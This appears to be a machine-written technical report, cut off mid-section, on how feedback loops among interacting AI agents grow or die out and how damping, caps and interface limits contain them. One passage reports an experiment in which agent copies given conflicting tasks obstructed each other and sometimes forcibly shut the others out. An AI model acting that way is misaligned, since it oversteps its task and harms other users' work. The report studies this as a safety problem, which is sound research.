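# Limiting feedback between interacting AI agents: damping, caps, rate limits, decoupling and staged updates

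## How agents that respond to each other form a feedback loop

An AI agent is a software system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human direction. Two or more agents that each change their behaviour in response to what the others do form a coupled adaptive system. One agent's action can change what the others do, and their responses can then affect the first agent. The group settles if the effect shrinks each time it goes around this loop, but if the effect grows, an error that would be trivial in a single agent can come to dominate the whole group's behaviour, even though each agent works well by itself.

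Engineers met this problem in supply chains, markets, road traffic and computer networks long before AI agents existed, and many of the remedies come from those fields. Designers can make each agent respond less strongly, cap its actions, let it act less often, cut or filter the links between agents, or change when each agent adapts. These methods all affect a few quantities that can be defined in a two-agent model.

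Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of AI safety research with a companion report on agents, lists perception, planning, memory and execution as the four capabilities that make up an agent. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text piece by piece, does the planning, and the software around it runs code, sends messages or calls other services. The companion report treats stability among agents as a separate safety principle because agents that have each passed a safety evaluation alone can still cause failures when they interact.

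### How agents adapt and become coupled

An agent is adaptive if its experience changes what it does next. An LLM agent can keep that experience in its context, the text the model reads before producing its next output, or in its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 109 tasks with one small model. Keeping past attempts in context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a high score, raised it to 51.6%. So an agent can be strongly adaptive even if its weights never change.

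Timing also matters for feedback, because new context can take effect on the next task, while weights change only after a round of training and those changes persist. Mirtaheri and colleagues also saw that agents relying on retained context looked up less information and often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. Such agents may be more likely to pass on errors they have received.

Agents are coupled when one agent's output can become part of another's input. This can happen through messages. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave 45 agents a shared forum, asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and had them review one another's findings. It can also happen through files. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program in a common codebase, each working on code that the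 others were changing. In a market, agents affect one another through prices. Agents that share a resource can affect one another through congestion, even if they never communicate. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes agents that each decide whether to try for a scarce resource, such as a charging slot or radio bandwidth, without knowing its capacity or the number of rivals.

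### The two-agent model

Let x and y measure how far two agents are from a resting point, a state in which neither would change anything. At each step, each agent responds to where the other was one step earlier:

x_next = a·y

y_next = b·x

Here a is how strongly the first agent responds to the second, and b is how strongly the second responds to the first. Suppose the first agent writes reports and the second edits them. Then x is the excess length of a draft, in hundreds of words, and y is the change in length the editor requests. With a = 1.5, the writer makes every change 1.5 times as large as the editor requested.

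With b = +1.5, the editor treats a long draft as a sign that the subject deserves more room, and asks for even more words. With b = −1.5, it asks for a cut 1.5 times as large as the excess. The table tracks a single draft that starts 100 words too long.

| Step | x, with b = +1.5 | y, with b = +1.5 | x, with b = −1.5 | y, with b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
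| 2 | 2.25 | 0 | −2.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.38 | 0 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0 | 5.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.59 | 0 | −7.59 |
| 6 | 11.39 | 0 | −11.39 | 0 |

The disturbance takes two steps to go around the loop, which changes x from 1 to a·b. This product is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a small disturbance. A loop with a gain of +2.25 is reinforcing, because the disturbance returns with the same sign and pushes x further in the same direction, while a loop with a gain of −2.25 is opposing, because the disturbance returns with its sign reversed.

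Systems correct errors through opposing loops. With a gain of −0.5, the excess would go from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 on successive trips around the loop and fade away. With a gain of −2.25, each correction is larger than the error that prompted it, so the draft swings from 225 words too short to 506 too long to 1,139 too short.

After n trips the disturbance is (ab)ⁿ times its original size. It dies out if ab is between −1 and 1 and grows if ab is outside that range. Neither a nor b alone determines which happens. If the editor is held at its resting point, the writer's deviation vanishes in one step, whatever the value of a, and the same is true of the editor when the writer is held at its own. Testing either agent by itself would therefore reveal no problem. The same writer, with a = 1.5, is safe with an editor that has b = 0.5, because the gain is then 0.75.

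Two pricing programs on Amazon ran a reinforcing loop of this kind in 2011. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* (2011) quotes the biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed that two booksellers were setting the price of a book about flies from each other's prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Slightly undercutting a rival and charging a fixed premium over one are both ordinary rules, but together they multiplied the price by 1.268 each day. Only a price of zero satisfies both rules, so the entire price counts as a deviation, and it grew until it reached $23,698,655.93.

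UPI (2011) reported that the prices later fell to $106.23 and $134.97, and that Eisen suspected an Amazon employee had corrected them manually. The higher price was 1.2706 times the lower, so bordeebook was apparently still applying its rule.

A loop can also run for a long time without growing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two LLM agents that answered each other for at least nine days after someone prompted them to relay each other's messages. However, a user had stepped in every few messages to make them write more. Because the exchange needed this repeated prompting, it looks more like a loop with a gain below 1 than a runaway.

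### Many agents

With more than two agents, many loops operate at once, and checking them pair by pair can miss instability. Suppose eleven agents compete for charging slots, and each lowers its own demand by 0.15 units for every unit by which any other agent exceeds its normal demand. The loop between any two of them has a gain of (−0.15) × (−0.15) = 0.0225, so a disturbance between those two alone would die out. But if all eleven start one unit above normal, each responds to ten units of excess and drops to 1.5 units below normal. On the next step, all of them rise to 2.25 units above normal.

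The general method uses a table of response strengths called the influence matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is how strongly agent i responds to agent j. Each step of the system multiplies the list of deviations by this matrix. Some patterns of deviation keep their shape and change only in size or sign. For example, when all eleven agents are equally far above normal, each step multiplies their deviations by −1.5. Other patterns may rotate through a cycle of shapes while they grow or shrink at a steady rate.

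These patterns' factors are the eigenvalues of the matrix, and the spectral radius is the largest of their absolute values. A typical disturbance is a mixture of patterns, so the pattern with the largest factor dominates in the long run. Every disturbance dies out if the spectral radius is below 1, and at least one pattern grows if it is above 1. In the two-agent model, the square of each eigenvalue equals ab, so the spectral radius is 1.5 per step for both loops. This matches the growth by a factor of 2.25 over a two-step trip.

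The eleven agents are unstable because they all move together. Sharing the same information makes this more likely, although shared information is not itself a feedback loop. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that received the same warning and applied similar decision rules made matching choices, and congestion persisted. In a related group task, giving agents private random numbers brought the group's losses close to those of agents choosing independently.

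A spectral radius below 1 means that deviations eventually shrink, but they can grow first. With a = 3 and b = 0.1, the loop gain is 0.3, so the loop is stable, yet a deviation of 1 in y becomes a deviation of 3 in x before it starts to shrink. If that first jump triggers a large purchase or deletes a file, later stability does little to repair the harm.

### The small-gain theorem

The influence matrix treats each response strength as a fixed number. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, dropped that assumption and allowed the parts of the loop to respond non-linearly and change over time. The analysis instead uses the gain of each part. For systems that move in steps, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity and Interaction Quality of a Heterogeneous Multi-Agent System*, define gain as the largest factor by which a part can amplify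 any input signal, measured over the whole run. By the small-gain theorem, a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1, because a signal then shrinks on every trip around the loop until it fades away.

This suits AI agents because a developer might be able to bound how much an LLM agent's output changes when its input changes, even though nobody can write down the agent's equations. The bound has to hold for every possible input, so a single prompt that provokes an extreme response would break it.

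Under the theorem, a product below 1 is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a loop with a product above 1 may still be stable. Suppose the writer triples every error of tone and removes every error in the figures, while the editor triples every error in the figures and removes every error of tone. Each has a gain of 3, so the product is 9, but one of them removes each error before it gets all the way around the loop.

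Ponomarev (2026), in *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis*, explains this caution mathematically. The theorem uses the norm of a matrix as the gain, and the norm can be larger than the spectral radius but never smaller. The phase of a signal, or how far its oscillations lag or lead, can also guarantee stability where the gain is high. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* gives a modified condition that is both necessary and sufficient for certain feedback systems. That condition applies to systems in which the effect of past inputs fades, which may not be true of an agent that keeps old messages in its context. For most agent systems, then, failing the small-gain test is a reason to investigate further.

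### Delay

Loop delay is the time it takes for an agent's action to affect what the agents observe. In the two-agent model, extra delay slows the growth but leaves the threshold at a gain of 1. Delay can change the threshold when an agent corrects an error that carries over from one step to the next, because the agent can keep correcting an error it has already fixed.

One agent is enough to show this. Let e be its error, and let the agent subtract k times the error it observes. On fresh data,

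e_next = e − k·e = (1 − k)·e

and the error shrinks whenever k lies between 0 and 2. At k = 1 it disappears at once. On data one step old, the rule becomes

e_next = e − k·e_previous

and the error shrinks only if k lies between 0 and 1. The table shows k = 1.5, which is safe on fresh data and unsafe on stale data. The error of 1 appears at step 0, and there was none before.

| Step | Error, fresh data | Error, data one step old |
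|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 3.63 |

The lower limit follows from considering errors that are multiplied by a fixed factor r at every step. Substituting into the rule gives r² − r + k = 0, whose two solutions multiply to k. When k is positive and no larger than ¼, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error fades. Above ¼, they are complex numbers of equal size, so each has size √k, and the error swings back and forth, shrinking if k is below 1 and growing if k is above 1. At exactly 1, it repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. With data two steps old, the limit falls further, to about 0.62.

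LLM agents are slow by the standards of control engineering. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which an LLM resets the goals of a fast controller every few seconds or minutes, while the controller acts within milliseconds. Du and Chan treat the model's response time as a loop delay, because the new goals are based on data the system gathered before the model began. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps following the old goals, which become more outdated. Du and Chan regard the widespread lack of formal stability proofs for such systems as the field's central open problem.

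### Where the linear model stops holding

In a linear model, doubling a disturbance doubles the response. Many smooth systems behave approximately this way near a resting point, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. Even there, the approximation needs care with LLM agents, because their output is made of tokens (words or fragments of words) and so cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

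Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, examined the jumps directly. Five agents discussed a health-financing policy for 20 rounds, and each message became context for the agents that spoke later. The model always picked its highest-scoring token, so an undisturbed rerun reproduced the transcript exactly. The researchers nudged the model's internal state at chosen tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the two leading candidate tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one led clearly.

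The researchers followed 15 of the changed transcripts to the end. All 15 continued to differ in wording, but only three reached a different final decision. The researchers had picked these cases because the text had already changed, so the count can't be used to estimate how often a small disturbance alters a decision in ordinary use. Because a change in wording did not always change the decision, a number like a = 1.5 can describe an LLM agent only as an average, over many runs, of how a measured quantity such as a price or a preference score responds.

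The point where the agents settle can also be hard to predict. In the classical linear models of opinion, people move towards weighted averages of one another's views, so the group never leaves the range of opinions it began with. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups of LLM agents often leave that range. It proposes that this happens because each agent has a hidden anchor, an internal belief that can differ from its opening statement. The groups settled within the range of these anchors.

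The linear model fails far from the resting point. Apart from the borderline case, it only allows a disturbance to die out or grow without end, whereas real agents run into budgets, length limits and prices that nobody will pay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen instead as destabilising dynamics. The agents' actions and environment change even when their strategies stay fixed. If the agents also adapt their strategies, the system has more ways to become unstable.

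Agents that respond to each other can get stuck in cycles. Q-learning, a method by which an agent learns from rewards how valuable each action is, reaches the best strategy under modest conditions when one agent uses it alone, but several agents with partly conflicting interests can use it and never settle. Suppose a game has two choices, and one agent is rewarded for matching the other while the other is rewarded for differing. Each time one adapts, the other has a reason to change again. This opposing loop cannot grow, because there are only two choices, so it keeps cycling. Automated bidders can fail to settle in a similar way, even in auctions whose rules make honest bidding the best strategy.

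Small changes can also cause abrupt shifts. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which changing how much learning agents experiment altered the number and stability of their equilibria. Such effects are harder to contain when agents act quickly. The main example Hammond and colleagues give is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. These programs act much faster than the people who oversee them.

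Chaos is the least predictable outcome. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but tiny differences in its starting state grow until its behavior can't be predicted. In some theoretical models of learning agents, chaos becomes typical as the number of agents rises. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in the frontier AI systems of 2025.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) found one ingredient of chaos, sensitivity to small differences at the start, in LLM committees. Five agents deliberated for 20 rounds on each of 12 policy scenarios, and exact reruns gave identical results. When the researchers reworded a scenario without changing its meaning, the committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. Decisions often depended less on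 the wording when the agents judged once and independently, which suggests that repeated exchange amplified existing differences. The researchers do not claim to have proved chaos, and an ordinary reinforcing loop with a gain above 1 would also drive nearby starting points apart at first.

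## What an amplification boundary is and how to find one

To lower a loop's gain, a designer needs to know where the gain comes from. In the Amazon case, all the growth happened at the point where bordeebook set its price above profnath's. That point is an amplification boundary, which is an interface between agents, or between agents and a shared resource, that makes disturbances larger.

The term "amplification boundary" has no settled technical definition, and researchers use similar phrases for other things. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calls a spectral radius of 1 a "critical propagation boundary", but this is a threshold value rather than a place in the system. Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, defines a "Coupling Amplification Factor" that compares how much agents' outputs differ with and without communication. A factor above 1 means communication made the outputs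 more varied, whether or not any disturbance grew.

### A place or a threshold

In the threshold sense, a boundary is the coupling strength below which disturbances die out and above which they grow. Grassi (2026), in *Theory of Dynamical Adaptive Coordination*, derives this threshold for two agents that affect each other only through a shared environment, which holds a gradually fading record of their past disagreements. The agents settle if four times their responsiveness times the square of the coupling strength is less than the rate at which that record fades. The coupling strength is squared because it acts twice in each feedback loop, once when the agents change the environment and again when the environment changes their incentives. If responsiveness and the fading rate are both 0.1, the threshold is a coupling strength of 0.5.

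In this report, "amplification boundary" means the place to reduce the gain. The term isn't needed for the threshold, which can already be described as the point where the loop gain, or the spectral radius in a larger group, reaches 1. The threshold determines how much a designer has to reduce the gain, but not where.

The link between two agents usually just carries a message, and the growth occurs in how the recipient responds. We therefore find the boundary by comparing what reaches the recipient with what it then does, using the same units for both. In the two-agent model, the writer and the editor both count in hundreds of words, and a and b are both 1.5. If the editor's requests were in thousands of words instead, a would become 15 and b would become 0.15. The loop gain would still be 2.25, but the editor would no longer look like an amplifier. When agents deal in different things,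 such as prices and quantities, one way around this problem is to compare percentage changes from normal.

An amplification boundary is different from a security boundary, which separates what an agent may access from what it may not. The two booksellers' prices were public, so access controls would not have stopped either from reading the other's. An amplification boundary also differs from a bottleneck, the part of a system with the least capacity. One person who approves every change may slow a group down, adding loop delay, without making any error larger.

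An error may start somewhere other than where it grows. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) describes traffic in which LLMs control the cars. The drivers' decisions differed slightly, and the braking rule that kept the cars a safe distance apart amplified these differences into instability along the line of cars. Reading one driver's reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

Sometimes the source of the errors is the only thing to fix. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. If they passed on the rest at their original size, the system had no amplification boundary, and the remedy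 would be a better planner.

### When no single link amplifies

In a loop with only one path, the total gain is the product of the gains at each interface. If every interface shrinks a disturbance, so does the whole loop, so an unstable loop of this kind must contain at least one amplification boundary, provided the units are consistent. An agent with several inputs is a harder case.

Among the eleven agents competing for charging slots, for example, each link has a strength of only 0.15, which is too weak to amplify anything alone, but ten links acting together do amplify. The boundary is therefore the agent's whole set of inputs. If the agents see only total demand, the boundary is their interface with the charging network.

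This boundary amplifies some disturbances and cancels others. If five of the ten agents rise by one unit and five fall by one unit, the eleventh does not move. A test that disturbs one agent at a time would miss the amplification.

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, proves a general version of this result for a simplified model of AI systems that keep adapting. Each agent can meet its own stability limit while the group is unstable. In one example, five agents form a ring, and each returns to its resting point at a rate of 0.1 while its two neighbours push it in the opposite direction to their own deviations. The ring becomes unstable when each link has a strength of about 0.062. At that strength, one neighbour held one unit from its resting point would shift the agent by 0.62 units, but two such neighbours would shift it by 1.24. Nagaraj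 tested the mathematics in simulations of the same model, not on trained AI systems.

The ring also shows why it can be a mistake to cut a link just because it carries disturbances. Suppose each link has a strength of 0.060, which is just low enough for the ring to be stable. If a designer cuts the connection between two neighbours, the threshold falls to about 0.058 and the group becomes unstable. Disturbances grow fastest when every agent moves in the opposite direction to its neighbours. An odd number of agents can't all do this in a ring, but cutting the connection turns the ring of five into a row, where they can.

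### Comparing the variance at successive agents

Supply-chain researchers have long located where swings in orders grow by comparing the orders each company receives from the one below it with the orders it places with the one above. If the orders it places vary more than those it receives, the company is adding to the swings. The bullwhip ratio is the variance of the orders a company places divided by the variance of a stated reference, either customer demand or the orders it receives.

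Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, extended the idea to LLM agents, which can place different orders even when they face the same demand. Let q(k, t) be the order that company k places in week t, with company 1 closest to the customer. The usual ratio compares variation over the weeks of a single run:

B(k) = variance over weeks of q(k, t) ÷ variance over weeks of q(k−1, t)

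Long and colleagues also repeated the same run many times with identical customer demand, and compared the orders across runs. This gives one ratio for growth along the chain and another for growth over time:

Ψ(k, t) = variance over runs of q(k, t) ÷ variance over runs of q(k−1, t)

Φ(k, t) = variance over runs of q(k, t+1) ÷ variance over runs of q(k, t)

A value of Ψ above 1 indicates a possible amplification boundary at company k. A value of Φ above 1 means differences between runs are building up at one company, for instance because an early mistake has altered its stock and backlog. Customer demand is the same in every run, so it cannot explain a high value of either ratio. Customers' orders therefore have zero variance across runs, so Ψ is defined only from the second company onward.

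Variance ratios multiply along a chain. In an example from *Deepbullwhip* (2026), four stages that each triple the variance together multiply it by 81. Variance is measured in squared units, so the typical swing becomes 9 times as large, the square root of 81. For the same reason, an agent that multiplies its input by 1.5 has a variance ratio of 1.5 squared, or 2.25.

The ratio can also exceed 1 without any amplification. Suppose an agent halves every disturbance it receives but adds random variation of its own with a variance of 2. If its input has a variance of 1, its output has a variance of 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, the same as for an agent that multiplies each disturbance by 1.5. A tester can tell them apart by making the input vary more. With an input variance of 10, the noisy agent's ratio falls to 0.45, while the amplifying agent's ratio stays at 2.25. Damping the noisy agent's response to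 others would do little about the disturbances it creates itself.

The ratio also depends on the period over which the tester totals the orders, as *Effects of time aggregation, product aggregation, and seasonality in measuring bullwhip ratio* (2024) discusses. A shop that orders every Monday exactly what it sold the week before has daily orders that vary widely, but its weekly orders vary no more than its weekly sales. *ISOMORPH* (2026), a supply-chain simulator, calculates a ratio for each location from totals over 30 time units, after discarding the first 365 units so that the starting conditions do not distort the result. A location adds variation if its ratio is above 1 and smooths it if the ratio is below 1. The ratio can be large for AI agents. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), the variance of AI retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand.

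### Measuring how fast similar runs drift apart

Variance ratios need a number at every interface, which a conversation may not provide. An alternative is to start two runs almost identically and measure how quickly they separate. Shimao and colleagues did this with their five-agent LLM committees. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each of three policy options. The researchers averaged these preferences across the committee and then calculated the average distance between runs:

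D(t) = average, over all pairs of runs i and j, of ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖

Here p_i(t) is the committee's average preference in round t of run i, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. If the slope is λ, the distance is multiplied by about e^λ each round. A positive slope means that differences grow from round to round, as in a loop with a gain above 1.

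In the experiment with reworded scenarios, Shimao and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on fixed hardware with all randomness removed. They wrote 20 versions of each scenario: the original, 10 rewordings and 9 versions with different formatting. They checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same. The slopes were positive in nearly all of the 12 scenarios. No new noise entered these runs after the start, so the growth must have come from the deliberation.

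The researchers also tested commercial models, whose outputs can vary between runs even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose its most likely output. This time they kept the wording fixed and repeated each run about 20 times. The table shows the slopes for one health-policy scenario and the growth they imply. In some committees, each agent had a role, such as defending rights, promoting equity or chairing the discussion.

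| Committee | Slope | Growth per round | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 2.2% | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 5.6% | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 9.9% | 5.0 times |
| Several models, with roles | 0.0519 | 5.3% | 2.4 times |

Adding roles to a single-model committee raised the slope, and so did mixing models. But adding roles to a mixed-model committee lowered it, so more diversity doesn't always make a committee less stable.

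These four slopes are weaker evidence of amplification than the results from the open model, as Shimao and colleagues acknowledge. Commercial services can introduce small random differences in every round. If these differences accumulated without amplification, the distance would grow in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, and the same line-fitting method would give a slope of about 0.05. Only the mixed committee without roles drifted apart much faster than that.

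Shimao and colleagues treat the slopes as empirical indices of instability. A mathematical test for chaos would use the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which extremely close states separate. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found this hard to estimate for LLMs when comparing pairs of slightly different runs of a single model. The runs' internal states moved closer together while both produced the same tokens, then jumped apart once one token differed. The slope therefore depends on which part of the run the researcher measures. The slope also has to flatten eventually, because two sets of preferences can only be so far apart.

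A slope describes the whole committee, so Shimao and colleagues changed one part at a time to find out where the growth came from. In the health scenario, removing the chair, whose job was to synthesise the discussion, lowered the slope, while removing any other role had almost no effect or raised it. Removing the chair was estimated to lower the slope in all five scenarios tested, though the evidence was strong in only two. The chair is therefore a likely amplification boundary in those committees.

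The researchers also shortened the agents' memory, which normally held 15 earlier arguments. Cutting it to 3 lowered the slope in all four scenarios tested, as did cutting it to 1 in the two scenarios where they tried it. So reusing old arguments seems to be one way small differences grow. Some divergence remained, perhaps because the agents could still see a table of everyone's current preferences.

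*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that even a single agent's runs can diverge early at temperature 0. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai say their experiment with altered tokens can't separate a group's amplification from what one agent would do alone, so they recommend comparing a single agent, agents that share a transcript, and agents that share nothing. If runs diverge just as fast without sharing, the interface between the agents is the wrong place for a limit.

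### Working out whether an error will spread

Some disturbances spread without growing, as when more agents come to believe the same false claim. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread much as epidemiologists model an infection.

Let s be a list of the probabilities that each agent currently relies on the claim. In each round, an agent that relies on it has a probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its output. Agents also drop the claim, through checking or forgetting, with probability δ. The matrix A records who reads whom: the entry in row i and column j is 1 if agent i reads agent j, and 0 if it does not. While few agents rely on the claim, two routes to the same agent rarely overlap, so their probabilities approximately add up:

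s_next ≈ (1 − δ)·s + β·A·s

The fastest-growing pattern is multiplied by 1 − δ + β·ρ(A) each round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. The claim spreads at first if this factor is above 1, which is the same as

β·ρ(A) > δ

Suppose five agents all read one another, so that ρ(A) = 4. If β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, then β·ρ(A) = 0.4 and the claim grows by 10% per round. If each agent reads only its two neighbours in a ring, ρ(A) falls to 2 and the claim shrinks by 10% per round, even though the agents are no better at spotting errors.

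The condition assumes that every link is equally persuasive and that each attempt to pass on the claim is independent of the others. LLM agents may break the second assumption because they tend to defer to an apparent consensus. Hearing the same claim from two agents could then be more than twice as persuasive as hearing it from one.

The condition can also be too easy to meet. When Xie and colleagues fitted their main model to four ways of arranging LLM agents, β was at least 0.37 and δ was at most 0.025. Any group in which messages can travel in a loop has a ρ(A) of at least 1, so with these values any loop would be enough for an error to spread.

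In a group without loops, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition is never met. Errors can still do damage there by travelling down a chain. With β = 0.92, the value fitted for a layered arrangement, a claim would pass through three links in a row at the first attempt 78% of the time. The condition therefore tests for self-sustaining spread and is of little use for predicting how far an error might travel in one pass.

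Passing work between agents can also reduce errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 500 chains in which each agent rewrote the answer from the earlier agents' output. Each answer was scored for hallucination, meaning unsupported or false claims. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Dividing the second score by the first gives an amplification factor of 0.644. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so whether an interface counts as an amplification boundary can depend on what the tester measures.

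### The case for intervening at the interface

The argument for placing limits at interfaces starts from the fact that agents can each work properly alone and still fail together. The two-agent model and Nagaraj's proof both establish this, and Reid and colleagues make the same point about practice, where some failures arise from the interaction rather than from a single faulty agent. Checking agents one by one is therefore not enough. The remedy could still be inside an agent, however, because making either one less responsive would also lower the gain.

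The next premise is that the people who need to limit the feedback often cannot inspect or change all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. When one organisation runs every agent, it can set rules for the whole system. When several organisations share a platform, each can usually see the design and records of only its own agents. On the open internet, an agent may meet other agents whose owners it cannot identify. The premise is weak in the first setting and strong in the other two, although even a company that runs every agent may be renting models it can't retrain.

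The argument also requires that someone can change the interface, and that changing it makes a difference even when the agents stay the same. The shorter memory in Shimao and colleagues' committees is evidence for this, as is Liu's finding that agents stopped influencing each other's outputs once their prompts no longer contained one another's text. MIT Media Lab's *intelligence is in the interaction* describes a simulated fishery in which the same greedy agents used two different coordination protocols. Under both, they overfished at first, and the fish population fell from about 2,500 to under 200. The outcomes differed only after that, and with one of the protocols the population never stabilised.

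The last two premises are in tension on the open internet, where agents are most opaque and no central authority can change the interface. But an owner still controls one end of every link to their own agent, and this can be enough. Suppose an unknown counterpart might respond up to five times as strongly as it should, so that b could be anywhere between −5 and 5. If the owner keeps their own agent's response below 0.2 in size, the loop gain stays between −1 and 1. The owner needs only a reliable upper limit on the size of the other agent's response.

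### Could better agents solve the problem?

Limits at the interface might be unnecessary if more capable agents noticed that they were in a harmful loop and stopped. The choice of agent does matter. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, three models followed the same procedure for discussing medical diagnoses. The probability that agents gave to the correct disease swung by an average of 0.26 during a run with Llama-3.1-70B, 0.12 with gpt-oss-20b and 0.09 with Qwen3-32B. Long and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the cost of running their supply chain more than anything else they tried, including spending limits.

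The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The researchers gave three copies of the same model incompatible tasks on the same machine. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and obstructed them in return, which provoked further escalation. This is a reinforcing loop, and it formed while each agent was only trying to do what it had been asked.

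Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to resolve the conflict. In many of these episodes, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions, undid the damage and asked a human to decide. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent shutting the others out by force or never settled. The interface does not explain this difference, so the objection has real support.

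But the final outcome doesn't show whether a disturbance grew before the group settled. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce, much as a stable loop can have a large first response before it settles. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, and concludes that coordination does not follow automatically from intelligence or from aligning each agent individually.

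All three agents in an episode were copies of the same model, so the result does not show how Mythos 5 would perform against a less cooperative model. An organisation that chooses all its own agents may gain most from choosing better ones. But it cannot choose agents that belong to someone else, and choosing better agents offers little protection if serious harm can occur before they understand what is happening.

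### Where a limit can sit

A limit can apply to an agent, a channel between agents or a shared resource. The owner of an agent can make it respond less strongly, or have other software check its actions before they take effect. The operator of a channel can delay, shorten or filter the messages on it, and the recipient's owner can do the same to incoming messages. The operator of a shared resource can set prices and quotas. Reid and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which slow or pause activity when total use passes a threshold.

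A limit can stabilize a loop without being at the amplification boundary. Suppose the writer has a = 3 and the editor has b = 0.5, which gives a loop gain of 1.5. Halving either number reduces the gain to 0.75. But if only b is halved and the editor asks for one unit too many, the writer will still add three units before the disturbance starts to shrink. Halving a instead would reduce this first jump to 1.5 units. Placing the limit at the boundary is better when a single large action could do harm.

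In larger groups, a limit's location also determines how much of the feedback it can affect. The table shows the effect of three changes on the eleven agents competing for charging slots, whose deviations initially grow by a factor of 1.5 per step.

| Where the limit sits | Change | Growth factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one agent | The agent stops responding to the others | 1.35 |
| On one link | One agent stops seeing one other agent's demand | 1.49 |
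| At the shared resource | The network reports only 60% of any excess demand to every agent | 0.90 |

Only the change at the shared resource makes the group stable, because it affects every response at once. Owners acting separately would have to stop four of the eleven agents from responding to make the other seven stable.

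## Damping: making agents respond less strongly

When the charging network reports only 60% of any excess demand, each agent aims for a smaller correction. Damping leaves the aim alone and shortens the step. The agent works out its preferred response as before, then moves only a fraction s of the way towards it. In the two-agent model:

x_next = (1 − s)·x + s·a·y

y_next = (1 − s)·y + s·b·x

Setting s = 1 gives the undamped model. With s = 0.3, a writer who would prefer to add 150 words to a draft at its normal length adds 45.

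Damping shrinks every move in the same proportion, whereas a cap holds back only large moves. If damping keeps 30% of each move, a writer who wants to add 10,000 words still adds 3,000. A delay postpones a move without shrinking it.

Averaging past data is easy to confuse with damping but can have the opposite effect. The single agent that subtracts k times its error at each step is stable on fresh data for any k below 2. Damping replaces k with s·k, which raises the limit on k to 2/s. If the agent instead subtracts k times the average of its last ten errors, the limit falls to about 0.49, because much of that average is out of date and acts like a delay.

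### Why damping works on one loop and fails on the other

With damping, each agent moves a fraction s of the way from its current position to its preferred response, which changes each eigenvalue μ of the undamped system to 1 − s + s·μ.

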